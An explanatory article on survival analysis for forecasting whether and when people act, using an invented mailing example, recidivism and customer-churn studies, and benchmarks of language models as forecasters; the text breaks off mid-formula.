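# Forecasting when people act and when they do nothing: how to test AI predictors

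## Events, non-events and the window in which they are counted

Forecasting human action means estimating whether and when people will do a particular thing. Criminologists want to know whether and when a released prisoner will return to prison, political scientists want to know how long a coalition government will last, and health economists want to know how long a patient will stay in hospital. Researchers in medicine and engineering developed the statistical methods for such questions to study how long patients live and how long machine parts run. That is why the methods are called survival analysis, and why even a marriage or a resignation can be called a "failure".

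The forecaster may now also be a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. It writes by producing likely words one after another. Researchers use these models to predict whether something will happen by a given date, what a customer or household will do next, and how a particular person would behave in a particular situation. Judging the predictions takes some care because people do nothing on most occasions when they could act.

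### An invented mailing

The following invented example also appears in several later sections. An organisation sends one message to 1,000 people, and all of them receive it. Within seven days, 300 reply and 700 do not.

| Day | Still silent at the start of the day | Replies that day | Replies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 850 | 60 | 210 |
| 3 | 790 | 35 | 245 |
| 4 | 755 | 20 | 265 |
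| 5 | 735 | 15 | 280 |
| 6 | 720 | 12 | 292 |
| 7 | 708 | 8 | 300 |

An *event* is a defined act by a defined person or group, here a recipient's first reply to this message. The *window* is the period in which the act counts, here seven days. A *non-event* is a case in which a person or group could have produced the event but did not do so within the window; the mailing has 700 of them. The *risk set* is everyone who could still produce the event at a given moment, and the second column gives its size each morning. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event occurs within the window. It is 30% for the full week but 15% if the window closes after one day.

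### What makes a silence a non-event

To count acts, an analyst must be able to say when each one happened. Allison (2016), in *Survival Analysis*, defines an event as a qualitative change that can be placed in time, ideally a near-instant move from one state to another, such as a death, a marriage or a promotion. For a quantity that changes gradually, the analyst can set a threshold and count each crossing as an event, recording when it happens.

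Researchers who study replies have had to decide what counts as one. The e-mail records used in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* contain only each message's sender, recipient and time. If Ann writes to Ben, and three days later Ben writes to Ann about something else, the analysis treats Ben's message as a reply that took three days. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) also used subject lines from Yahoo Mail, and grouped messages by subject and by the "Re:" that the software adds to replies. Under that rule Ben has not replied to Ann, so the same three days contain a non-event instead of an event.

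The length of the window matters as much. "She did not reply" is a much stronger statement after a year than after an hour. Kooti and colleagues found that, between people who had each answered the other at least five times, half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. An hour's silence from a regular correspondent is therefore ordinary, but after a week a reply is probably not coming. The mailing's recipients are slower, and only half of their replies come on the first day.

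The window also needs a starting point. Singer and Willett's 2003 textbook, quoted in *A Framework for Investigating Event Occurrence*, says to start the clock when nobody in the group has yet had the event and everybody could have it. NCRM's *Event history*, training material for social researchers, starts the clock for a first birth at age 15. The starting date can differ from person to person. *Event History Modeling*, by Box-Steffensmeier and Jones, puts a member of Congress first elected in 1992 and another first elected in 1994 at the same zero, and treats the choice of zero as a matter of theory that statistics cannot settle. The end of the window can also be vague. Metaculus' *question checklist*, a guide for people who write questions for that forecasting website, calls for absolute dates, because a reader ten years later may not be able to tell when "the next 100 years" began.

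And a silence counts as a non-event only if the person could have replied. If the message never arrived, the woman who "did not reply" was never in the risk set. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which people leave the risk set when they have the event or when observation of them stops. The second case is called censoring, and from then on nobody can know whether they acted.

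Records often don't show who was in the risk set. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem in software that suggests songs, articles or restaurants. A click shows that the user saw the item, but a missing click may mean either that she saw it and passed or that she never came across it. The paper's model infers which is more likely. The more strongly it predicts that she would like an item, the more it treats a missing click as evidence that she never saw it. For example, a devoted Radiohead listener who has not played a particular Radiohead song has probably not heard of it.

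The same reasoning applies to a variant of the mailing in which 100 of the 1,000 addresses are dead. The 300 replies then come from 900 people, so the base rate among those who could reply is 33%, and a person who gets the message stays silent with probability 2/3. The chance that a silent person got the message is

(0.9 × 2/3) ÷ (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1) = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86.

If a recipient answers 95% of the messages that reach her, her chance of staying silent after getting one is 0.05. The probability that she got the message, given her silence, then becomes 0.045 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.31, so the message most likely never reached her.

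Political scientists have thought hard about which non-events to count, such as wars and revolutions that did not take place. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to keep only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, had already described a drawback of leaving cases out. Their data set covers pairs of countries, year by year since the Second World War, and 1,042 of its 303,814 observations (0.34%) were at war. Many pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, have hardly any dealings with each other, so scholars often keep only neighbours, or pairs that include a major power. King and Zeng call this reasonable and practical, but it changes the question, because the data then give the rate of war among the selected pairs rather than among all pairs.

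Both points apply to the mailing. Dead addresses have to be removed because nobody there could reply. Removing people who seldom answer their mail is a choice, and the higher base rate it produces applies to a different group of people.

### Whether, when and how often

Researchers can ask whether people in a group act, when they act, and how often. Allison shows why analysts should consider the first two questions together, using a study that followed 432 people for a year after they left Maryland state prisons. An analyst who records only whether each person was arrested loses information, because an arrest in the first week counts the same as one in the last. An analyst who records only the time until arrest has no value for people who were not arrested during that year.

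In the mailing, 300 of 1,000 people replied. The column of daily replies shows when they did so. The average is about 2.2 days, but it leaves out the 700 people who didn't reply. The table doesn't show how often people replied, because it counts each person once, at the first reply. Measuring that would take a log of every message each person sent, and a rule for when someone who has replied can do so again. For some subjects, how often an event happens can't be ignored. Box-Steffensmeier and Jones list nine militarised disputes between Nicaragua and Costa Rica from 1948 to 1987, the shortest lasting a day and the longest 342 days. Recording only that a dispute occurred would leave out most of that history.

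*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) separates scheduled events from unscheduled ones. Next quarter's growth figure will come out at a known time, so only its value is uncertain. For a war or a volcanic eruption, both whether it will happen and when are uncertain. Replies to a message are also unscheduled, as are most of the actions people want to forecast in others.

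Forecasters can answer in more or less detail. A *best guess* names a single outcome, which for any one recipient of the mailing, with no other information, is "no reply". A *probability* gives a number, here 30% for a reply within the week. This is much more informative, since a forecaster who puts the chance of a reply at 1% and one who puts it at 49% make the same best guess. A *full distribution* divides 100% among the possible reply times and, in Hoga and Lehmann's setup, a last point for "later or never". For the mailing, the seven days get 15%, 6%, 3.5%, 2%, 1.5%, 1.2% and 0.8%, and the last point gets 70%.

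Adding up the parts of the distribution gives the probability for a shorter window, such as 21% by the end of day two. A single 30% for the week isn't enough to work this out, because it fits a rush of replies on the first morning as well as a rush on the last evening. Forecasting sites accept both kinds of answer. Metaculus, for example, takes a single probability on a yes/no question and has a separate type for questions such as "When will humans land on Mars?"

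### Putting an AI system to the test

Researchers test AI systems on these matters in three main ways. The simplest is the *dated question*, which asks whether something will happen by a deadline. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 questions that software generates and regularly updates, all about events whose outcome nobody knows when the system answers. All its questions are yes/no, as Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, so they test timing only through the deadline.

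A test can instead give the system a record of past events, each with a type and a time, and ask it to predict the next one. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2026), the record is the history of one case within an organisation, and the system predicts the next activity, its time, and the time left until the case closes. *EVIL* (2026) starts with a very crude forecaster, a program that always predicts the median gap between events and the most common event type, and improves it through 100 rounds of automated search. *Enhancing Temporal Awareness in LLMs for Temporal Point Processes* (Chen and Gan, 2026) adapts language models to the task.

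Under the business-process definition, the system always sees less than the whole record, so there is always a next event. "Nothing more will happen" can therefore never be the right answer, and silence appears only as the length of a gap between events.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses household surveys, which are also records, but with entries at fixed intervals. A model is given a household's recent answers and predicts the next ones, such as how much the household will spend or whether a renter will own a home by the next round. Huang and colleagues compare each model with a forecast of no change, which repeats the household's last answer.

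The remaining form uses a *simulated person*, a language model prompted to behave as a human user, respondent or participant would. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, about 2.12 million interactions. It gives models one user's profile and history, along with the video or product shown to that user, and asks them to predict everything the user did next, such as liking, sharing or buying. The models could predict that the user did none of these things, but they overestimated how often people act.

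Silence in all of these forms is a demanding test, partly because it is common and leaves little trace. Kooti and colleagues found that users answered about a quarter of the day's mail when little arrived and less than 5% when about 100 messages did, though that mail included advertisements and other messages that need no answer. A mail server logs only the messages people send, so a researcher has to construct each non-event from a list of the people who could have acted, and as with the missing clicks, that list may not exist. Yet a forecaster who knows nothing can be right 700 times in 1,000 by answering "no" for every recipient of the mailing.

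Language models can still err by predicting too much change. In some of Huang and colleagues' tasks, models predict the probabilities that people state for events such as losing a job or moving house. In the four basic tasks of this kind, 26.9% of answers exactly repeated the person's previous answer. Most models beat the no-change forecast on amounts and categories, such as spending and employment status, but none did on stated probabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models underestimating how far beliefs persist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat the no-change forecast where people had changed their answers, but this gain was smaller than their loss where people had not.

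## The chance of acting now, given silence so far

The mailing's base rate of 30% applies to a recipient on the morning the message arrives, not to someone who has already been silent for three days. Of the 755 people still silent on the fourth morning, only 55, or about 7%, reply before the week is out. Survival analysis provides the tools for getting from the 30% to the 7%.

### From daily replies to a survival curve

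The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that a person has not acted by time t. The *hazard*, h(t), is the rate of acting at time t among those who have not yet acted. If replies are counted daily, the hazard for a day is the number of replies that day divided by the number of people still silent that morning.

| Day | Replies ÷ risk set | Hazard | S at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
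| 1 | 150 ÷ 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 60 ÷ 850 | 0.071 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 35 ÷ 790 | 0.044 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 20 ÷ 755 | 0.026 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 15 ÷ 735 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 12 ÷ 720 | 0.017 | 0.708 |
| 7 | 8 ÷ 708 | 0.011 | 0.700 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the daily probabilities of not replying up to that point. The probability of not replying on day 1 is 0.850, and the probability of then not replying on day 2 is 1 − 60/850, or 0.929, so the probability of being silent after two days is 0.850 × 0.929 = 0.790. Statisticians call the result the Kaplan-Meier estimate, after Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). In the mailing it equals the share of people still silent, because the organisation observes everyone for the full week. The method becomes useful when the organisation loses track of some people before the week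 ends.

If time runs continuously, the hazard is a rate per day. In a very short time dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the people still silent will act, so S falls by h(t)S(t)dt. Dividing by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). Since S starts at 1, adding up the falls gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where the *cumulative hazard* H(t) is the total of h from the start to time t. It is not a probability and can exceed 1. For the mailing, S(7) = 0.7, so H(7) = −ln 0.7, or about 0.357. The seven daily hazards in the table add up to slightly less, 0.340, because each one divides by the morning's risk set, which shrinks as the day goes on.

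### Counting the people who are still silent

The organisation does not know how long its 700 silent recipients will take. It knows only that each of them needs more than seven days, if they reply at all, so all 700 cases are censored. (Some of the 700 will never reply, but the week's record doesn't show which.)

A censored case still carries information, which enters through the *likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Someone who replies at time t stayed silent until t and then acted, so that person contributes h(t)S(t) to the likelihood. Someone still silent when observation ends at time c contributes S(c). The analyst multiplies these contributions and picks the hazard that makes the product largest.

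With a constant hazard h, the 300 repliers and 700 silent people in the mailing give

h³⁰⁰ × exp(−5,558h).

All recipients together spent 5,558 days at risk, counting a reply on day 3 as three days and a silent recipient as seven. The product is largest at h = 300 ÷ 5,558, or 0.054 a day, which implies an average wait of 18.5 days. Dropping the silent recipients leaves only 658 days at risk. The estimated hazard then rises to 300 ÷ 658, or 0.456 a day, and the estimated average wait falls to 2.2 days, the average among those who replied.

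The 18.5-day estimate assumes a constant hazard, which fits badly here because it implies that 5% of recipients reply on the first day, when 15% did. But the bias doesn't depend on that assumption, since counting every silent person's wait as seven days, the shortest it could be, already gives an average of 5.6 days.

The same thing happens with real records. *Developing a Machine Learning Model for Personalized, Predictor-Centric, Adaptive Intervention* analyses 387 attempts to give up vaping, which young people logged in a smartphone app. Of these, 278 ended in relapse, after 3.33 days on average. The other 109 were still going after 5.85 days on average. The average over all 387 is 4.0 days, which is a minimum because the 109 unfinished attempts could only get longer.

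Bouliotis, Underwood and Froud (2024), in *Predicting the time to get back to work using statistical models*, followed 3,161 people in a British employment programme for a median of 715 days. Only 906 of them (29%) found a job during the follow-up. The reported median time to a first job, about 254 days, appears to describe only those who found work, since the median for the whole group cannot be that short.

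Kaplan and Meier give an example in which leaving out censored items causes a large error. Engineers start testing 100 items, of which 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. A year after the first batch they add 1,000 more, of which 750 fail in their first year, and then the study ends. The 250 survivors of the second batch are censored at one year. Leaving them out gives an estimated two-year survival of 15 ÷ 850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their method uses both batches to estimate survival through the first year, (30 + 250) ÷ 1,100 = 0.255, and only the first batch to estimate survival through the second, 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. Multiplying the two gives an estimated two-year survival of 0.127.

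That calculation assumes that the 250 censored items would have fared like the others in their second year. More generally, the method assumes that when observation stops is unrelated to how long the person or item would have lasted. Kaplan and Meier mention that this may fail for patients who move out of the state. In the mailing, it would fail if the organisation lost track of people who changed jobs and those people were also less likely to reply. An analyst can't detect the problem from the observed times alone, because a model with independent losses will always fit them, and so has to find out why people dropped out of the data.

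The curve also ends when observation ends. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the other half is alive after 1,000 days, Kaplan and Meier advise reporting a survival of 0.50 at 1,000 days, not at infinity. The median can be estimated only if the curve falls to one half. In *Association between early treatment response and long-term smoking cessation*, a study of smokers who took the drug cytisine, the curve reaches one half after about three months, so half had relapsed by then. The mailing's curve stops at 0.70, so we know only that its median is longer than a week.

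### Comparing people by their hazards

So far every recipient has the same hazard. A forecaster usually knows something about each person, and the most common way to use it is the Cox model:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here x is a characteristic of the recipient, such as whether they have written to the organisation before (1 if they have, 0 if not). The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. The factor exp(β) is the *hazard ratio*. A value of 2 means that, on every day, people with x = 1 who are still silent reply at twice the rate of those with x = 0 who are still silent.

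The analyst can estimate β without knowing h₀(t). Each time someone replies, the model gives the probability that the reply would come from that person rather than from anyone else in the risk set. If three people are still silent and one has twice the hazard of each of the others, the chance that the next reply comes from her is 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1), or one half. h₀(t) multiplies every term in the fraction, so it cancels out.

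*Predictors of time until return to work and duration of sickness absence* applies the model to people in insecure work who were on sick leave with common mental disorders, using data from two trials and one cohort study. The event is the end of the absence. After adjustment for gender, symptom severity and confidence about going back to work, the hazard ratio for people who were unemployed at the start was 0.47. At any given point, the unemployed who were still on sick leave were coming off it at about half the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 0.84, so the difference could be large or fairly modest.

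Readers can easily mistake a ratio of rates for a ratio of waiting times. *How to help unemployed find jobs quickly* (Graversen and van Ours, 2008) reports a Danish experiment that randomly assigned about half of newly unemployed workers to a mandatory programme. The assigned workers' job-finding rate was 30% higher than the control group's, but their median unemployment was only 18% shorter, at 11.5 weeks against 14.

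The Cox model also assumes that the ratio stays the same over time, and it often doesn't. When Bouliotis and colleagues fitted the model to their job seekers, four variables failed a test of this assumption.

When records come in days, months or survey years, a logistic regression can do the work. The analyst makes one row for each person in each period that the person begins still at risk, with a 1 if the event happens in that period and a 0 if it doesn't. The mailing becomes 5,558 rows, 300 of them with a 1. The model is

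log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + βx,

where αₜ gives each period its own baseline and exp(β) is an odds ratio. Someone who replies on day 3 contributes (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃ to the likelihood, and someone silent all week contributes seven factors of the form 1 − h. Logistic regression multiplies exactly these terms, so it deals with censoring without any special provision.

*Money, Work, and Marital Stability* (Killewald, 2016) used this approach to study divorce. It covers 6,309 couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American households since 1968. Of these couples, 1,684 divorced or permanently separated. The others count as a 0 in each period until they leave the study. The model lets the risk of divorce vary with the length of the marriage. Killewald measured employment in an earlier year than divorce, because a couple heading for divorce may change how much they work.

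For marriages from 1975 onwards, a husband's full-time job was associated with lower odds of divorce (odds ratio 0.746). An otherwise typical couple had a 2.5% chance of divorcing in the next year if he worked full time and 3.3% if he didn't. If those annual chances stayed constant for ten years, about 22% of couples in which the husband worked full time would divorce, compared with 29% of the others. This is an association, and Killewald notes that unmeasured differences between couples could explain some of it.

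The same regression works for the behaviour of AI systems. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes in which a language model chose, at each of 20 steps, between a small immediate reward and a larger one for waiting until the end. They treated the first time the model took the small reward as the event, and episodes in which it waited through all 20 steps as censored.

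### A falling hazard when nobody changes

The mailing's hazard falls from 15% on the first day to about 1% on the seventh. Each recipient may become less likely to reply as the message sinks down the inbox, but nearly the same figures can arise if each recipient's daily chance of replying stays constant.

Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 recipients are fast repliers, who each have a constant 50% chance of replying on any day when they are still silent. The other 750 are slow repliers, who each have a constant 1% chance.

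| Day | Fast, still silent | Slow, still silent | Expected replies | Hazard of the whole group | Hazard in the mailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 750 | 133 | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 125 | 743 | 70 | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 63 | 735 | 39 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 31 | 728 | 23 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 720 | 15 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 713 | 11 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 4 | 706 | 9 | 1.3% | 1.1% |

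About 300 people reply within the week, as in the mailing. The group's hazard falls in much the same way, because fast repliers leave the risk set sooner. They make up a quarter of it on the first morning and about one person in 180 on the seventh, when the group's hazard is almost that of the slow repliers.

In continuous time, the fall has an exact formula. If a share p of the people still silent have constant hazard a and the rest have constant hazard b, the group's hazard is pa + (1 − p)b. It falls at the rate p(1 − p)(a − b)², which is the variance of the individual hazards, so it falls faster the more those people differ. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models (2026)* extends the result to borrowers whose own hazards also change. The group's hazard then drifts by the average change in the individual hazards minus their variance.

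Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply the idea to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. They imagine two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard. In their example, 80% of people have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, so the combined hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 although no individual's hazard changes. They make the same point about people who have stopped smoking. In *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse*, the odds of relapse for people who had quit at least two years earlier were 0.14 times those for people in their first three months. This could be because each ex-smoker's risk falls with time, because those most likely to relapse have already done so, or both.

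To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know more about each person than how long they took to act. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023) uses such information on unemployed people in Sweden, including their earlier jobs, incomes and spells of unemployment. In 2006, 70% of newly unemployed people found work within six months. Of those still unemployed then, 55% found work in the next six months.

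Mueller and Spinnewijn trained a model to predict who would find work, and tested it on people it had not seen. They then measured how closely the differences it predicted between people later in a spell of unemployment matched who had found work early on. These lasting differences alone would lower the job-finding rate from 70% to 62.5%, about half of the observed fall. This is a lower bound, since the records do not capture everything that matters. When they added differences that showed up only across a person's repeated spells, the share rose to as much as 84%. So most of the fall came from better-placed people finding work first, though probably not all of it.

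Mixing fast and slow repliers also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose a better subject line doubles every recipient's hazard. At first, the group that gets the better line replies at twice the rate, but it runs out of fast repliers sooner. By the end of day 3 it has more replies, 290 per 1,000 against 241, yet its hazard at that moment is only 0.72 times the other group's. An analyst who compared the hazards only at that moment would wrongly conclude that the better line discourages replies.

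Assigning the two subject lines at random would not prevent this bias, because the groups start out alike but become different as people leave. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized (2022)* calculates how the observed hazard ratio drifts under several distributions of people's underlying hazards. If the hazards follow a gamma distribution, a common choice, the observed ratio tends towards 1, which looks like no effect.

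### Revising a forecast after silence

Survival analysis, as Hoga and Lehmann point out, deals more with inference than with forecasting. But a survival curve already contains the forecasts. Among people still silent after t days, the chance of a reply within the next w days is

1 − S(t + w) ÷ S(t) = 1 − exp(−[H(t + w) − H(t)]).

Only the hazard still to come enters the formula. How much silence should change a forecast therefore depends on the shape of the hazard.

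Three hazards with different shapes can each give a 30% chance of a reply within seven days. The first is constant at 5% a day. The second is the mailing's, which falls over time. The third rises in proportion to the time elapsed, as it might for an invitation that asks for an answer by the end of the week.

| Days of silence | Constant: next day | Constant: by day 7 | Falling: next day | Falling: by day 7 | Rising: next day | Rising: by day 7 |
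|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 30% | 0.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 26% | 7.1% | 18% | 2.2% | 29% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 18% | 2.6% | 7% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 10% | 1.7% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 5% | 1.1% | 1% | 9.0% | 9% |

As silent days pass, the chance of a reply the next day stays level if the hazard is constant, falls if the hazard falls and rises if it rises. The chance of a reply by day 7 falls in all three cases, because the forecast is 1 − S(7) ÷ S(t), and S(t) shrinks with every silent day while S(7) stays the same. When the deadline is fixed and the forecaster has learned only that nothing has happened, the probability should never go up. How fast it should fall depends on the hazard, and after three silent days the correct forecast is 7%, 18% or 25% in the three cases.

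The forecast for a recipient picked at random is the same whether the hazard falls because people change or because fast repliers leave. In the mixed group, a recipient initially has a 25% chance of being a fast replier. After three days of silence, that chance is 0.25 × 0.125 ÷ (0.25 × 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.97), or about 4%. The forecast for the next day is then 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 3%, the same as the group's hazard on day 4.

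The two explanations lead to different forecasts once the forecaster knows more about the person. If Ann is known for certain to be a fast replier with a constant hazard, and the message reached her, her chance of replying tomorrow is still 50% after three silent days. If everyone's hazard falls as the message gets buried, hers has fallen too. A reminder could restore the first day's hazard if the message has been buried, but it would do little if almost everyone yet to reply is a slow replier.

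People looking for work make this kind of forecast about themselves. In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa used two surveys that followed job seekers over time. People's expectations strongly predicted whether they found work, but people did not lower those expectations as their unemployment went on. That would be right for someone who knew that their monthly chance of finding work, while still looking, was constant. Most people can't know that, and a long unsuccessful search is some evidence that their chances were lower than they thought. Job seekers were too optimistic overall, especially the long-term unemployed.

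## Telling "never" from "not yet"

In the mix of fast and slow repliers described above, each slow replier who hasn't yet answered has a 1% chance of replying each day. At that rate, about 340 of the 750 would answer by day 60. A real mailing also reaches people who will never answer. A forecaster who assigns them even a small daily chance of replying will keep expecting replies that don't come.

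The *split-population model* sets those people apart. It assumes that a share p of the group will never act, however long the wait, and that everyone else will act sooner or later. The survival function of the whole group is then

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t),

where S₀(t) is the survival function of the people who will act. S₀(t) eventually falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at p. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because cured patients never relapse. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits it to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952).

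The likelihood has the same form as before but uses this S(t). Someone who has replied must be in the group that acts, while someone still silent when observation ends could be in either group.

For the mailing, p = 0.69 and a constant hazard of 0.49 a day for the other 31% give a rough fit. After seven days the share of eventual repliers still silent is exp(−0.49 × 7), or 0.032, so

S(7) = 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.032 = 0.70.

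Of the 700 silent people, 690 will never reply and 10 have not replied yet. The probability that someone who has been silent for seven days will never reply is therefore

p ÷ S(7) = 0.69 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.986.

After one day of silence the same calculation gives only 0.69 ÷ 0.88, or 0.78.

### Three models of the same week

The 0.986 depends on the model, and one week of replies can't show whether the model is right. The table compares three models with the mailing. In the first, 69% of people never reply and the rest have a constant hazard, as above. In the second, 67% never reply and the hazard of the rest falls over time. In the third, the survival function is (0.31 ÷ (0.31 + t))^0.113, so the hazard falls steadily but slowly enough that everyone eventually replies.

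| Day | Replies so far in the mailing | 69% never reply, constant hazard | 67% never reply, falling hazard | Everyone replies eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 210 | 194 | 207 | 203 |
| 3 | 245 | 239 | 242 | 235 |
| 5 | 280 | 283 | 280 | 275 |
| 7 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 14 | | 310 | 323 | 351 |
| 60 | | 310 | 330 | 449 |

The model in which everyone replies fits the week better than the rough split-population model, which predicts 30 too few replies on the first day. A split-population model with a falling hazard fits better than both. The three models' forecasts for day 60 range from 310 to 449 replies. For one person who has been silent for a week, the chance of a reply by then is 1.4%, 4% or 21%, depending on the model.

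Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different parameter values or models explain the observed data about equally well. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) explains that if some people take longer to act than the study lasts, the data cannot distinguish them from people who never will. An analyst who stops observing too early may therefore count slow people as never acting and overestimate p.

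The remedy is to keep watching until S₀(t) is close to zero. *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) describes the ideal as a long plateau after the last event, with many people still under observation. The mailing has no plateau, since eight people replied on its last day. A second week would help a good deal in telling the three models apart, because they predict 10, 23 and 51 further replies in that week.

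There are also formal tests of whether a study lasted long enough. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* describes one that assumes the study was long enough and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small study could pass such a test because it contains too little evidence. A fixed rule is no substitute for these tests. Cancer doctors may by convention call a patient cured five years after diagnosis, but *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) points out that this convention is separate from the statistical condition.

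Even a long plateau shows only that the hazard is very small. Suppose the last reply comes on day 14 and the organisation watches the remaining 690 people until day 60, a total of about 31,700 person-days without a reply. If each person had a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no replies in that time would be about 4%, so the true hazard is probably lower. If it is, and it stays constant, at most about 4% of these people would reply in the following year. Most forecasts can treat a hazard that low as "never".

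### Who goes back to prison

Criminologists have the same difficulty with people who leave prison. *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1987; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1989) studied people who left North Carolina's prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. Schmidt and Witte searched the state's records in April 1984, so they could follow each person for 70 to 81 months. Most such studies at the time stopped after three years or less. They had complete records for 4,618 people. They estimated their models on 1,540 and tested them on the other 3,078, of whom 37% had gone back to prison.

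The hazard of return rose at first, then fell very quickly. Schmidt and Witte tried five standard distributions for the waiting time, each with and without a group who never return. The table gives the largest gap during the follow-up between the predicted and actual share of the test group who had returned.

| Shape of the waiting time | Largest gap, everyone returns eventually | Largest gap, some never return | Predicted return within 25 years, if everyone returns eventually |
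|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 7.9 points | 2.4 points | 94% |
| Weibull (hazard rises or falls steadily) | 4.9 | 1.7 | 89% |
| Lognormal (hazard rises, then falls) | 3.7 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Loglogistic (hazard can rise, then fall) | 4.0 | 1.1 | 78% |
| LaGuerre (a flexible curve) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 52% |

One extra parameter cut the lognormal model's largest gap from 3.7 points to 0.5. With that parameter, the model estimates that 45% will ever return. Without it, the model forecasts that 78% will return within 25 years. The data stop before seven years, so we can't use them to check either figure directly. Schmidt and Witte cite a few studies with very long follow-up, which suggest that about half of such people eventually return.

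The LaGuerre model did almost equally well with and without the extra group. Its 25-year forecast of 52% is not far from 45%, although it assumes everyone goes back eventually. A forecaster can therefore make a reasonable 25-year prediction without settling whether some people never return.

The records cover only North Carolina, so the 55% who "never" go back include people who died or went to prison in another state. This doesn't matter for forecasting how many people North Carolina's prisons will receive, but it means the 55% is not the share who gave up crime. *Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988) also analysed a second group, whom the state released between July 1979 and June 1980.

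A split-population model can also separate what affects whether people act from what affects when. Schmidt and Witte let personal characteristics change both the chance of ever returning to prison and the time to return among those who do. Age, time served, earlier imprisonments and a serious alcohol problem were associated with both. Race, sex and hard-drug use were associated only with whether people returned. Having a felony or a property crime as the last offence was associated only with when they returned. Some of these results depend on the assumed shape of the hazard. When the hazard was assumed to be constant, age, earlier imprisonments and alcohol were no longer significantly associated with timing.

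Adding the extra group improved predictions about individuals much less. Schmidt and Witte used a Cox model to pick the 1,127 people in the test group with the highest predicted risk, and 532 of them (47%) did not go back to prison. Of the 1,951 people they predicted would stay out, 540 (28%) went back. The split-population models had about the same error rates, because they ranked people in nearly the same order.

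The models were better at identifying people who would stay out of prison than people who would return. Among the 10% with the lowest predicted risk, only 13% returned, whereas among the 10% with the highest, about a third did not. Schmidt and Witte attributed this difference to the overall return rate, which was below half. They concluded that the predictions were not accurate enough to justify keeping people in prison longer.

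### Customers who leave without notice

A shop's customers have all bought something at least once, and a forecaster has to judge whether they have stopped for good. Subscribers have to cancel to leave, but a bookshop's customers can leave without telling the shop. A customer who hasn't bought anything for four months may have left or may not have needed a book.

*Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) aims to identify which customers are still active. Its model, the Pareto/NBD, assumes that an active customer buys at random moments at a steady average rate λ and has a constant hazard μ of leaving for good. Both rates follow gamma distributions across customers. For the whole customer base, the time until leaving therefore has the same kind of survival function as the time until reply in the mailing model where everyone eventually replies.

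For each customer, the model needs only three numbers: how many repeat purchases they have made (the *frequency*), when they made the last one (the *recency*), and how long the shop has been observing them. The dates of earlier purchases add no information because the model assumes the customer bought at a constant rate.

Suppose that a customer last bought something s weeks ago. There are two ways to explain the silence:

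- The customer is still active and has not bought anything, which has probability exp(−(λ + μ)s).
- The customer left before buying anything else, which has probability μ ÷ (λ + μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)s)].

The probability that the customer is still active is the first of these divided by their sum, or

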